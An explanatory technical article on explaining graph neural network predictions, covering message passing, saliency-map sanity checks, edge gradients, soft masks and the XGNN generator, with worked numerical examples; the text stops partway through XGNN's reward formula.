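# Explaining graph neural networks: why discrete, irregular structure matters, and how subgraph explanations differ from saliency maps

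## Images, graphs and the networks that read them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that connect pairs of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a social network they are people and friendships, and in a bank's records they are accounts and transfers. A GNN can predict, for instance, whether a molecule causes mutations or whether an account belongs to a fraudster. Like most neural networks, GNNs don't give reasons for their predictions, so researchers have built methods called explainers that pick out the nodes, edges and input features behind a prediction.

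Many of the tools for explaining neural networks come from work on images. The best known is the saliency map, a score for every pixel, usually drawn as a heat map. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019), which introduced the first general-purpose explainer for graph neural networks (GNNs), argued that such tools suit graphs badly. Researchers still dispute how far that argument holds, and judging it requires some idea of what a GNN computes.

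A digital image is a grid of pixels. An image classifier typically receives every picture at one fixed size, and each pixel away from the border has eight neighbours in fixed positions, such as directly above or to the upper right. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, depend on this regularity. They slide a small filter across the picture. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, one for the centre and one for each neighbouring position, and each weight applies to the same relative position wherever the filter is placed.

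Unlike images, graphs need not follow a regular grid. One molecule may have ten atoms and another thirty. A node may have one neighbour or hundreds, and those neighbours have no inherent order or position. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the early methods, lists this irregularity first among the difficulties. Making each pixel a node and joining the pixels that touch turns an image into a graph, but this loses direction, because the graph records that two pixels touch and not which one lies above the other.

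A computer stores a graph with n nodes as two tables. The adjacency matrix A has n rows and n columns, with a 1 where two nodes are connected and a 0 where they are not. The feature matrix X has one row of d numbers per node, describing properties such as which element an atom is. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) write a GNN as a function from the pair (X, A) to a prediction y. An image's pixel values correspond to X. Its A would be the same for every image of that size, so people don't write it down. In graph data, A varies from one input to the next, so an explanation has to account for it.

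### One graph, many matrices

A graph with four nodes and the edges 1–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 is a triangle (2, 3, 4) with node 1 attached to node 2. Exchanging the names of nodes 1 and 2 changes the adjacency matrix, even though the graph's structure stays the same.

```
     original            1 and 2 exchanged

     1  2  3  4               1  2  3  4
1    0  1  0  0          1    0  1  1  1
2    1  0  1  1          2    1  0  0  0
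3    0  1  0  1          3    1  0  0  1
4    0  1  1  0          4    1  0  1  0
```

The two matrices differ in eight of their sixteen entries, but both describe the same graph, a triangle with a tail. There are 24 ways to number four nodes, and for this graph they produce twelve different matrices. There are more than six quadrillion ways to number the atoms in an 18-atom molecule.

The numbering of a graph's nodes is arbitrary. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that a molecule's solubility does not depend on the order in which a chemist lists its atoms. A network whose answer changed with that order would be responding to the file rather than the molecule. This also rules out treating the adjacency matrix A as a small black-and-white picture and running an image network on it, because the pattern in any corner of A would change with another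 numbering.

The requirement takes two forms. Let P be a permutation matrix that reorders rows, so renumbering the nodes turns A into PAPᵀ and X into PX. A function φ that gives one answer for the whole graph must be permutation invariant: φ(PAPᵀ, PX) = φ(A, X). A function f that gives one answer per node must be permutation equivariant: f(PAPᵀ, PX) = P f(A, X), so each node keeps the same answer when the nodes are renumbered.

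### Message passing by hand

GNNs meet this requirement through message passing, which the network repeats once per layer. Ying and colleagues divide it into three computations. For each pair of neighbours, a message function turns the two nodes' current numbers into a message. For each node, an aggregation function combines the incoming messages into one. Its result must not depend on the order of the messages, a condition that sums, means and maxima all meet. An update function then combines the aggregated message with the node's own numbers to give its new ones. Every node uses the same three functions, so one trained network can process graphs of any size.

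Suppose each node of the four-node graph starts with a single number: 3, 2, 4 and 8 for nodes 1 to 4. Let the message be the sender's number, and let the update be twice the node's own number plus the aggregate. (A real layer learns its weights, usually handles many numbers per node, and passes the result through a nonlinear function.)

| Node | Own value | Neighbours' values | Sum | New value with sum | Mean | New value with mean |
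|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 4, 8 | 15 | 19 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 2, 8 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 2, 4 | 6 | 22 | 3 | 19 |

Listing node 2's neighbours as 8, 3, 4 would not change the result. Multiplying A by X gives the same four sums, so the whole layer is 2X + AX. The entries of the adjacency matrix enter the arithmetic as ordinary numbers, even though only 0 and 1 have a meaning there.

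Averaging discards the number of neighbours, which summing preserves. Nodes 2 and 3 receive the same mean, 5, although node 2 has three neighbours and node 3 has two. The difference is clearest when every node starts with the same number. If that number is 1, the sums are 1, 3, 2 and 2, which are the numbers of neighbours, while the means are all 1. With averaging, every node then gets the same new value in this layer and every later one, so the network cannot detect the shape of the graph.

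Three designs appear often in the literature on explanation. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the messages from a node's neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) also sums them, but it first counts each node as one of its own neighbours and scales each message down according to how many neighbours the sender and the receiver have. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

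### How far information travels

A second layer repeats the procedure on the new values. With sum aggregation, node 1 now holds 2 × 8 + 19 = 35. Written in terms of the four starting values, that is

5x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ + x₄,

whereas after one layer it was only 2x₁ + x₂. Nodes 3 and 4 lie two steps from node 1, and their values arrive with the second layer. In general, L layers bring a node information from up to L steps away and from nowhere beyond. One of the five copies of x₁ has travelled to node 2 and back again.

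A prediction's computation graph consists of the nodes and edges that can affect it through the network's layers. Ying and colleagues based their method on the observation that the computation graph and its features, together with the trained network, fully determine the prediction, so an explainer can ignore everything else. For node 1 in the two-layer network above, the computation graph contains all four nodes and every edge except 3–4. Deleting that edge leaves node 1's final value at 35, because a value sent from 4 to 3 in the first layer gets only as far as node 2 in the second and would need a third layer to reach node 1.

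That last result depends on using a plain sum. In a GCN, deleting edge 3–4 changes how many neighbours nodes 3 and 4 have, which changes the scaling of the messages they send to node 2, so the deletion does affect node 1.

### What there is to explain

Most GNN explainers explain a single prediction by a trained network whose weights are fixed. They run the network on the original input or altered versions of it, or inspect its internal values and gradients. The result may be a score for each node or edge, or a subgraph explanation, which is a part of the graph identified as responsible for the prediction. A smaller body of work looks for patterns that characterise a model's overall behaviour.

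Nerini and colleagues insist on distinguishing explanations of the model from explanations of the world. They argue that a network may have learned patterns that do not match what people believe about the data, and that a good explanation reports the network's patterns. Wrong predictions need explaining too. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) show a GCN misclassifying a graph that contains a five-node ring. They take their explainer's output as a sign that the network had failed to pick up the ring. An explainer that highlighted the ring anyway would have correctly identified a pattern in the data but might have misrepresented what the network had learned.

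Some GNNs label nodes and others label whole graphs, and the two tasks need different explanations. Ying and colleagues built a node-labelling test called BA-Shapes, a single graph of 700 nodes. It consists of a random network of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" (a square with a triangular roof) attached to it. The GNN must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. The same edge can be decisive for one node's label and irrelevant to another's. To explain one node's label, an explainer only needs to search that node's computation graph, which is usually a small neighbourhood.

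When the label belongs to the whole graph, the network adds a readout, a final step that pools all the node values into one vector, again by something like a sum or a mean. Every node contributes to the prediction, so the explainer has to search the entire graph. Explanations of a single node's label tend to be one connected piece, because messages have to travel along edges to reach that node. With a readout, the responsible parts can be disconnected, such as two groups of atoms at opposite ends of a molecule. Ying and colleagues, who note this difference, suggest keeping only the largest connected piece in chemical applications, which simplifies the explanation but could discard one of the groups responsible for the label.

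### Two test cases

Tests of explainers repeatedly use the same two collections of graphs, and *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) still relies on both. In each collection, the GNN labels whole graphs.

MUTAG consists of real molecules. In 1991 Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues gathered published results of the Ames test, which measures whether a substance causes mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria, and modelled 188 of the compounds in *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*. The machine-learning version sorts these into 125 with high mutagenic activity and 63 with little or none, according to the survey of graph kernels *Literature Review* (2022), so a model that always predicted "mutagenic" would be right about two-thirds of the time. Yuan and colleagues count an average of 17.93 atoms and 19.79 bonds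 per molecule. Other sources give 26 atoms, probably because they include hydrogen. Morris, Kriege and colleagues (2020) mention in *TUDataset*, the collection that distributes MUTAG, that molecular datasets differ in whether they do so. X records each atom's type, out of seven.

All 188 of these compounds contain a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens, NO₂) and an aromatic ring, as the title of the 1991 paper states, so the presence of either feature cannot separate the two classes. Papers on explanation often treat the nitro group and the carbon ring as the correct explanation for a mutagenic molecule, which is doubtful for these compounds. The main determinants Debnath and colleagues reported were properties of the whole molecule, namely how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water and the energy of one of its electron orbitals.

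The name "MUTAG" is also used for more than one dataset. Ying and colleagues use it for a larger set of 4,337 molecules, which *NICE* (2026) and others call Mutagenicity. Molecules in that set average 30.32 atoms, and the reference explanation consists of NO₂ and the amino group NH₂. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a "Mutag" of 2,301 molecules with about 30 atoms each, evidently drawn from the larger set. The atom count is the quickest way to tell which dataset a paper uses.

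BA-2Motifs is artificial, so its makers know what separates the classes. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) generated random graphs by the Barabási–Albert method, which adds nodes one at a time and favours links to nodes that already have many. They attached a motif (a small pattern of connected nodes) to each graph, using a house for half of them and a five-node cycle for the rest. The GNN has to classify each graph by its motif. The set holds 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each, and every node starts with the same features, all ones, so only A distinguishes the classes. The task is easy for a suitable network; *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports a three-layer GIN with 100% accuracy on held-out graphs.

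The usual scoring counts an explanation as correct if it highlights the motif. But a house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so the two classes differ by a single edge inside the motif. The graphs average 25.48 edges, about what we would expect if those with a cycle have 25 and those with a house have 26. If so, a network that sums over the whole graph could classify it correctly by counting edges, without detecting a house, and an explanation that accurately reflected this would score badly.

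## Saliency maps and what they show on a graph

Suppose a network has classified a photograph as a dog. The simplest saliency map measures how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Write y for that score and x for the image. The derivative of y with respect to an input value is large where a small change to that value would move the score a lot, and one backward pass through the network computes all these derivatives. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the squared-gradient map adds up three squares:

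Mᵢ = Σ_c (∂y/∂x_ic)²

Here c runs over the red, green and blue values of pixel i. Squaring discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

Sensitivity also differs from contribution. If the score is y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ is zero, y is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂, but x₁ contributes nothing to it. Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its derivative, xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ, which gives 0 for x₁ and 2x₂ for x₂.

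The response of a real network can level off, and then both of these methods fail. Take y = min(x, 1) at x = 2. The derivative there is zero, so both scores are zero, although the input clearly produced the output of 1. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, to the real input:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂y(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dt

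With a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer produces a set of feature maps, coarse grids whose values are high where the network has detected some pattern. Let F_kp be the value of feature map k at position p, and Z the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each feature map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

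α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂y/∂F_kp

M_p = max(0, Σ_k α_k F_kp)

Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad modify the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, a unit that outputs max(0, z). SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.

### Outlines without a model

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), researchers at first compared these methods largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to replace visual judgement. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the maps before and after. The second compares maps from a properly trained network with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than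 95% of them. If the maps hardly differ, they can't show much about what the network learned.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same when the weights became random. The results for integrated gradients and Input×Gradient were mixed. A bird in the photograph remained recognisable in their maps after several blocks of the network had random weights. Rank correlations reflected this resemblance when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began when signs were included.

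The maps that survived looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. (These edges are unrelated to the edges of a graph.) Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance with a tiny network that applies one three-by-three filter and a ReLU, then sums over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are active. In a patch of uniform sky, the filter is active everywhere or nowhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an outline, the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filter's weights are random.

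Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the saliency map resemble the input. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so Input×Gradient is zero there whatever the network has learned, and the digit stands out. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) confirmed that the multiplier carries the input's structure into the map. It also found that the conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text, so they may not hold for graphs either.

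Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later argued that the choice of task had biased the results of these tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may highlight the digit, which is also what a correct map should highlight. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image and trained one network to recognise the addition and another the digit. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

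In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found a more general problem with the weight test. Maps do well on it if they change when the weights are randomised, so pure noise does as well as any map can. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass. When Binder and colleagues blurred image regions and measured how well each map predicted the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. They also pointed out that a map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised, because those layers can't use a part of the image that the lower layers ignore, such as a stretch of lake surface, whatever their weights are.

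Researchers still use the weight test, though with more modest claims. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the measures of whether an explanation is true to the model, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing it necessary but not sufficient. Results still vary with the method and the network. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of photographs of diseased crops, randomising the final classifier cut the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, the correlation was still 0.75 and fell to about 0.3 only when earlier layers were randomised too. SmoothGrad maps had changed substantially in the 2018 test with shuffled labels.

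*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the maps themselves. It treats a backward pass as a distribution over routes from the output to the input. Randomising the weights moved this distribution about as far from the original as the distribution for a fully random network, even for methods whose pixel maps kept some of their old structure. Different computations can therefore produce similar maps, and the weight test is better for casting doubt on a method than for ranking methods.

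### From pixels to nodes

Chaszczewicz credits two papers from 2019 with bringing saliency methods to graph neural networks. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) replaces pixels with nodes and leaves the formulas nearly unchanged. Its gradient map scores node n by the length of the vector ∂y/∂Xₙ with negative entries set to zero, where Xₙ is the node's row in the feature matrix. Its version of Grad-CAM sums over nodes instead of image positions.

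Pope and colleagues tested the methods on molecules and on scene graphs, in which the nodes are objects in a photograph and the edges are relations between them. To measure fidelity, they hid every node scoring above 0.01 and recorded how much accuracy fell. On TOX21, a toxicity dataset, it fell by 0.53 for gradients and 0.11 for Grad-CAM. The higher score does not establish that gradients found the more important atoms. The gradient maps marked almost every atom, and nearly the same atoms for both classes, so hiding them probably erased most of the molecule. Grad-CAM marked almost entirely different atoms for the two classes, so they hid fewer for each. They preferred Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size because it distinguished the classes.

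Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) ran the sanity checks on graph saliency maps in *GNN-VIEW*, which introduces a tool for weather models that pass messages between points on the globe. They randomised all the weights of one such model with five different seeds. For both integrated gradients and Input×Gradient, the trained model's maps were less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to one another. The spatial patterns in the integrated-gradient maps they examined looked almost nothing like the inputs, so the outline problem did not recur. Removing the highest-ranked inputs also changed the forecasts more than removing inputs at random.

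The contrast with the 2018 findings is smaller than it looks, because these methods produce signed scores, and integrated gradients maps also changed in 2018 when the comparison counted signs. The result is still good evidence that a saliency map on a graph can depend on what the model learned. But the tool's maps score weather variables at grid points and times, not the connections between points.

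### Who infected whom

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) tests three methods on an artificial problem with a known rule. Each node is a person who is sick or healthy, and immune or not. Directed edges are relationships, some of them virtual. A sick person infects everyone they have a non-virtual edge to, except immune people. A one-layer network has to predict everyone's state after one step.

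Two of the methods were guided backpropagation and the squared gradient, which Baldassarre and Azizpour call sensitivity analysis. The third was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the output value, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions until it reaches the original features. The shares add up to the output, apart from small losses.

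| Person to explain | Sensitivity analysis | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, infected by a sick neighbour | Mainly the person's own state | The sick neighbour, with little weight on the edge | For infection: the neighbour's sickness and the non-virtual edge. Against: the person's initial health |
| Immune, with a sick neighbour | The person's immunity (negative gradient) | The sick neighbour | Mostly the person's own features, weakly opposed by the neighbours |

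Baldassarre and Azizpour found the LRP explanations closest to how a person would describe the events. Sensitivity analysis correctly showed that the output would rise most if the person had been "more sick" to begin with, but nobody in this dataset can be more sick, because the feature takes only two values, −1 and +1. Guided backpropagation missed immunity, the actual reason the person stayed healthy, because it discards negative gradients.

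The network's design also affected the results. When the network took the maximum over incoming messages and a person had two sick neighbours, all three methods highlighted only one of them. When it summed the messages instead, the methods found both, but the network sometimes made wrong predictions for an immune person surrounded by sick ones. Baldassarre and Azizpour based these findings on a handful of worked cases, and they judged the explanations against the rule that generated the data, not against what the network had learned.

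Each edge in this task has a feature marking it as virtual or not, so each method had something to score. Many graphs have no edge features. Baldassarre and Azizpour argued that in these graphs neither gradients nor relevance reach the connections, even though the presence of a connection is itself information. This hardly matters in an image, because highlighting two adjacent pixels implicitly highlights the link between them. For graphs, they suggested collecting relevance at every message-passing step to show the route from one node to another.

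### Differentiating with respect to an edge

A more direct reply is to differentiate with respect to the entries of the adjacency matrix A, since even edges without features have entries there. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, who also relate these derivatives to learned edge masks, give edge (i, j) a weight ω_ij and define its edge gradient as

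∂Φ(v; G)/∂ω_ij

where Φ(v; G) is the network's output at node v of graph G. In an unweighted graph, they evaluate the derivative at ω_ij = 1.

For example, suppose a target node sums the features xᵢ of three neighbours, +1, +1 and −1, each with a learned weight ωᵢ of 1. Its output is ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ = 1. The derivative with respect to a neighbour's feature is its weight, which is 1 for all three. The derivative with respect to an edge is the sending node's feature.

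| Neighbour | Feature | Node gradient | Edge gradient | Output if the edge is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The node gradients cannot distinguish the neighbour that lowers the output from the two that raise it, whereas the edge gradients match the effect of deleting each edge. However, Input×Gradient on the nodes also gives +1, +1 and −1, so not every method from image work shares the plain gradient's failure. Squaring the edge gradients would also make all three equal again.

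Edges and nodes come apart more clearly in a deeper network. In the two-layer example on a triangle with a tail, the nodes started with 3, 2, 4 and 8, and node 1 ended with 35. Giving each edge one weight for both directions turns that result into

4x₁ + 4a₁₂x₂ + a₁₂²x₁ + a₁₂a₂₃x₃ + a₁₂a₂₄x₄.

| Edge | Edge gradient | Drop in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 26 | 23 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2–4 | 8 | 8 |
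| 3–4 | 0 | 0 |

Input×Gradient gives the four nodes scores of 15, 8, 4 and 8. All four nodes contribute, but the scores don't show that the edge 3–4 is irrelevant. Pope and colleagues turned their heat maps into molecular fragments by joining adjacent highlighted atoms, and the same procedure here would include the edge 3–4.

The mismatch for edge 1–2 arises because part of node 1's value travels to node 2 and back, crossing the edge twice. This produces the term a₁₂²x₁, whose slope at a₁₂ = 1 is 6, although deleting the edge removes only 3 from it. He and colleagues show that the mismatch disappears in linear networks if each layer has its own copy of every edge weight. The gradient for one copy then equals the effect of deleting that copy. For example, the second-layer message from node 2 to node 1 carries 19, which is both the gradient and the effect of deletion. This equality is not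 guaranteed in nonlinear networks, although He and colleagues note that simple saliency maps are a consistently strong baseline in published comparisons.

### Nodes that all look alike

In BA-2Motifs every node has the same features, all ones, but gradients can still give the nodes different scores. If all four nodes in the example start with 1, the gradients for node 1's output are 5, 4, 1 and 1. According to the analysis by He and colleagues, they differ because a node's gradient is a sum over all the paths from that node to the target, and the number and strength of those paths depend on position. Similarly, an edge feature that is identical everywhere can receive a gradient if the network uses it, although Baldassarre and Azizpour treat identical edge features like missing ones.

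A gradient of 4 for node 2 implies that raising its feature from 1 to 1.1 would raise the output by 0.4, but no node in the dataset has the value 1.1. The gradient also doesn't measure the effect of the node's presence. Setting node 2's feature to zero lowers the output from 11 to 7, while deleting the node and its edges lowers it to 4, because information from nodes 3 and 4 can then no longer reach node 1.

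Averaging makes the problem worse. If the network takes the mean of the neighbours' values instead of the sum, node 1's output is 9 in any graph where every node has a neighbour. Yet the node gradients are about 4.3, 4, 0.3 and 0.3. A heat map would show a clear pattern that comes from the graph and the network's design, much as an edge detector's picture comes from the photograph. The edge gradients are all zero, as they should be, if the software computes the mean by dividing by the total edge weight. If it scales the messages by the edge weights but still divides by the original number of neighbours, the edge gradients will show a pattern too.

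## Why an edge cannot be treated like a pixel

An edge gradient measures the effect of changing a connection's value by a small amount, but in most graphs two nodes are either connected or not. Ying and colleagues doubted saliency maps on graphs partly for this reason, noting that gradients on an adjacency matrix can be very large over very small intervals. *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training* (2021) makes the stronger claim that no one can directly calculate a gradient for a discrete adjacency matrix. That is wrong for most networks, as the edge gradients computed earlier illustrate. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) calls the gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix a natural extension of image methods. It is still unclear whether this gradient describes any change that could happen to a graph.

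The survey by Yuan and colleagues sets out the case against image methods most fully. It has four premises:

- The adjacency matrix holds only 0s and 1s. A method that adjusts its input gradually cannot adjust the connections in the same way, and a mask with fractional values destroys the discreteness of the matrix.
- Graphs are irregular. Nodes have different numbers of neighbours, and nobody can resize two graphs to the same number of nodes and edges.
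- Structure often decides the label. If the nodes have no labels of their own, scoring them one by one may be meaningless, and image methods cannot explain structures or the routes that messages take.
- People find graphs harder to read than pictures or sentences.

The claim about structure is too strong, because the survey's comparison of methods lists squared gradients and guided backpropagation as able to score edges. Separate scores don't show which edges matter only in combination, which weakens the case for these methods but doesn't rule them out.

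The difficulty of reading graphs affects every explainer, including those designed for graphs. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two molecules that can cross the blood-brain barrier. The explanations pick out a chain of carbon and nitrogen atoms in one and a ring in the other, and a reader who knows no chemistry can't tell whether either makes sense.

Discreteness and irregularity are more serious obstacles.

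### Half an edge

A pixel's brightness usually takes one of 256 values, so it can move by 1/255 of its range and still be a pixel. An unweighted edge can only move by its whole range. Suppose a network's output depends on the weight a of one edge like this:

f(a) = ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5)

A GNN can compute this function with two hidden units. The output rises from 0 at a = 0 to 0.5 at a = 0.5, then falls to 0 at a = 1.

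If a were a pixel at full brightness, the gradient there, −1, would be accurate, since dimming the pixel by 1/255 raises the output by 1/255. An edge can only be kept or deleted, and deleting this one has no effect because f(1) and f(0) are both 0. Yet we would predict from the gradient that deletion raises the output by 1, and we would conclude from a trial at half strength that the edge is worth 0.5. Both numbers describe the function correctly, but neither measures the difference in output between the graph with the edge and the graph without it.

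A gradient can also miss an effect that exists. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ReLU(a) at a = 0, where the computed gradient is 0 although adding the edge would raise the output by 1. The paper studies attacks, in which someone adds or deletes edges to make a network misclassify a node. Attacks are a useful test of edge gradients because the attacker flips the edges and sees the result. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) notes that earlier attacks had assumed the gradient stays constant while an edge flips. According to *EvA* (2025), a flip can raise the loss when the gradient predicts a fall.

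Wu and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, also came from image work. In the example, the derivative is 1 between a = 0 and a = 0.5 and −1 between a = 0.5 and a = 1, so it averages to 0, which is the true effect of deleting the edge. Completeness guarantees this match for a single edge. When several edges change together, it guarantees only that their shares add up to the total effect, and one edge's share can differ from the effect of deleting that edge alone.

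To test integrated gradients, Wu and colleagues deleted edges one at a time around a single illustrative node in a two-layer GCN. Most deletions had little effect, but the plain gradient gave almost every edge some importance. Integrated gradients, computed in 20 steps, matched the effects of the deletions. They then attacked 100 random nodes from each of three datasets. Attacks using plain gradients left between 4% and 6% of the nodes correctly classified, and those using integrated gradients left 0% or 1%. The network's normal accuracy on two of these datasets was about 81% and 70%, so even plain gradients found many damaging changes.

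Discreteness makes plain edge gradients less reliable but doesn't rule them out. The function f is an awkward case because its slope changes sign between 0 and 1. If the slope keeps the same sign over that range, the gradient at a = 1 gives the correct direction of the effect of deleting the edge, but not necessarily its size. He and colleagues report that this condition holds surprisingly often in practice. Some graphs also have meaningful intermediate values, such as networks of Bitcoin traders who rate one another from −10 to +10.

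Sometimes the obstacle is only the software. *RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) notes that some popular GNN code takes a list of existing edges instead of a matrix, which leaves no obvious place for a fractional entry. In *PGM-Explainer*, Vu and Thai (2020) could not run GNNExplainer on one network because that network's code did not accept fractional connections.

### Evidence that comes from the mask

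Many explainers multiply the input by a mask, a set of weights that sets how much of each element to keep. A discrete mask contains only 0s and 1s, while a soft mask can also contain values in between, which allows gradient descent to adjust it. In the example above, an algorithm adjusting a soft mask to maximise the output would settle on a = 0.5, and rounding that value to 0 or 1 would remove the effect. The effect is an example of introduced evidence, a change in the prediction caused by mask values that no real input contains.

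The idea of introduced evidence, which Yuan and colleagues list as a drawback of soft masks on graphs, comes from work on images. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) observed that painting part of a photograph green may suggest grass, and so raise the score of an animal that often appears with grass, such as a giraffe. They also produced a mask that stops the classifier from recognising a tabby cat, even though the photograph looks almost unchanged to a person.

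Their main defence was to blend the image with a substitute instead of blacking parts out:

E = X ⊙ M + A ⊙ (1 − M)

Here X is the image, M is the mask, A is the substitute image and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. A was a heavily blurred copy of X half the time, and a random colour with added noise otherwise. The random choice kept the mask-producing network from exploiting any one substitute. Dabkowski and Gal also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring mask values, and suggested producing small masks and enlarging them, which smooths them.

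Graphs share this problem with images, but some of the easiest of these remedies depend on the pixel grid. Blurring a photograph produces another photograph, but an edge in an unweighted graph is either present or absent, with no value in between. Enlarging a small mask also requires a grid.

Discrete masks can still introduce evidence, although Yuan and colleagues say they avoid this because they add no new numerical values. The green patch in the photograph came from an all-or-nothing choice, and Dabkowski and Gal counted even cropping as a source of new evidence. Deleting edges likewise leaves a valid matrix of 0s and 1s, but that matrix may describe a graph unlike any the network has seen. Gradient descent also can't adjust discrete masks directly, so an explainer has to search, use reinforcement learning or approximate the 0s and 1s with values close to them.

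### A half here, a hundredth there

A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, so the network's design does not make any pixel away from the border more influential than another. But a GNN that averages its messages gives each neighbour a weight of 1/2 at a node with two neighbours and 1/100 at a node with a hundred. If all the messages are otherwise alike, the gradients will also differ by a factor of fifty. A cutoff of 0.1 would then highlight both neighbours of the first node and none of the second's, even though each set of neighbours fully determines its node's average.

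The gap is smaller in a GCN, which divides each message by √((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)), where d_u and d_v are the numbers of neighbours of the sender and the receiver. If a hub has 100 neighbours that are connected only to it, each neighbour's message gets a weight of 1/√(2 × 101), or about 0.07. If a node has two neighbours, and each of them also has two, each message gets a weight of 1/3.

Low scores for edges around a hub are correct, because removing one message out of a hundred changes an average very little. Wu and colleagues also found that nodes with many neighbours were harder to attack. But comparing raw scores across nodes, or applying one cutoff to a whole graph, is misleading. Ranking the edges that arrive at a single node removes this distortion, so saliency scores are still useful on irregular graphs but must be interpreted with more care.

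Graphs also vary in size, which causes a different problem. Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to produce a mask for any new photograph in a single pass, at more than a hundred images a second. Its output was a grid at a quarter of the image's resolution, which they then enlarged to fit. A fixed grid doesn't work for molecules. One with 17 bonds needs 17 mask values in no particular order, the next may need 40, and stretching the first mask won't make it fit the second molecule. A trained network can still produce masks for graphs of any size if it scores one edge at a time, and some later explainers work this way.

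### Growing a graph to suit a class

Input optimisation, an image technique, needed more thorough rebuilding for graphs. It produces an abstract picture of what a network associates with a class in general, without explaining any particular prediction. The researcher starts with random pixels, keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the class score.

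*XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why this fails on graphs. Backpropagation cannot directly optimise a discrete adjacency matrix. An abstract graph is hard to draw and has no clear meaning, whereas an abstract image can still show recognisable patterns. The resulting graph may also break rules such as valence, the limit on how many bonds an atom can form, because such rules are not differentiable and can't simply be added to the optimisation.

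Their method, XGNN, trains a second network to build a graph one edge at a time. At each step the generator chooses a starting node from the current graph. It then chooses an end node, either from the same graph or from a set of new nodes, one of each type. For MUTAG, that set contains one atom of each kind in the dataset. Since adding an edge is not a differentiable operation, XGNN uses reinforcement learning, which needs only a reward for each step:

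R = (p − 1/ℓ) + λ₁ · F + λ₂ · R_rules

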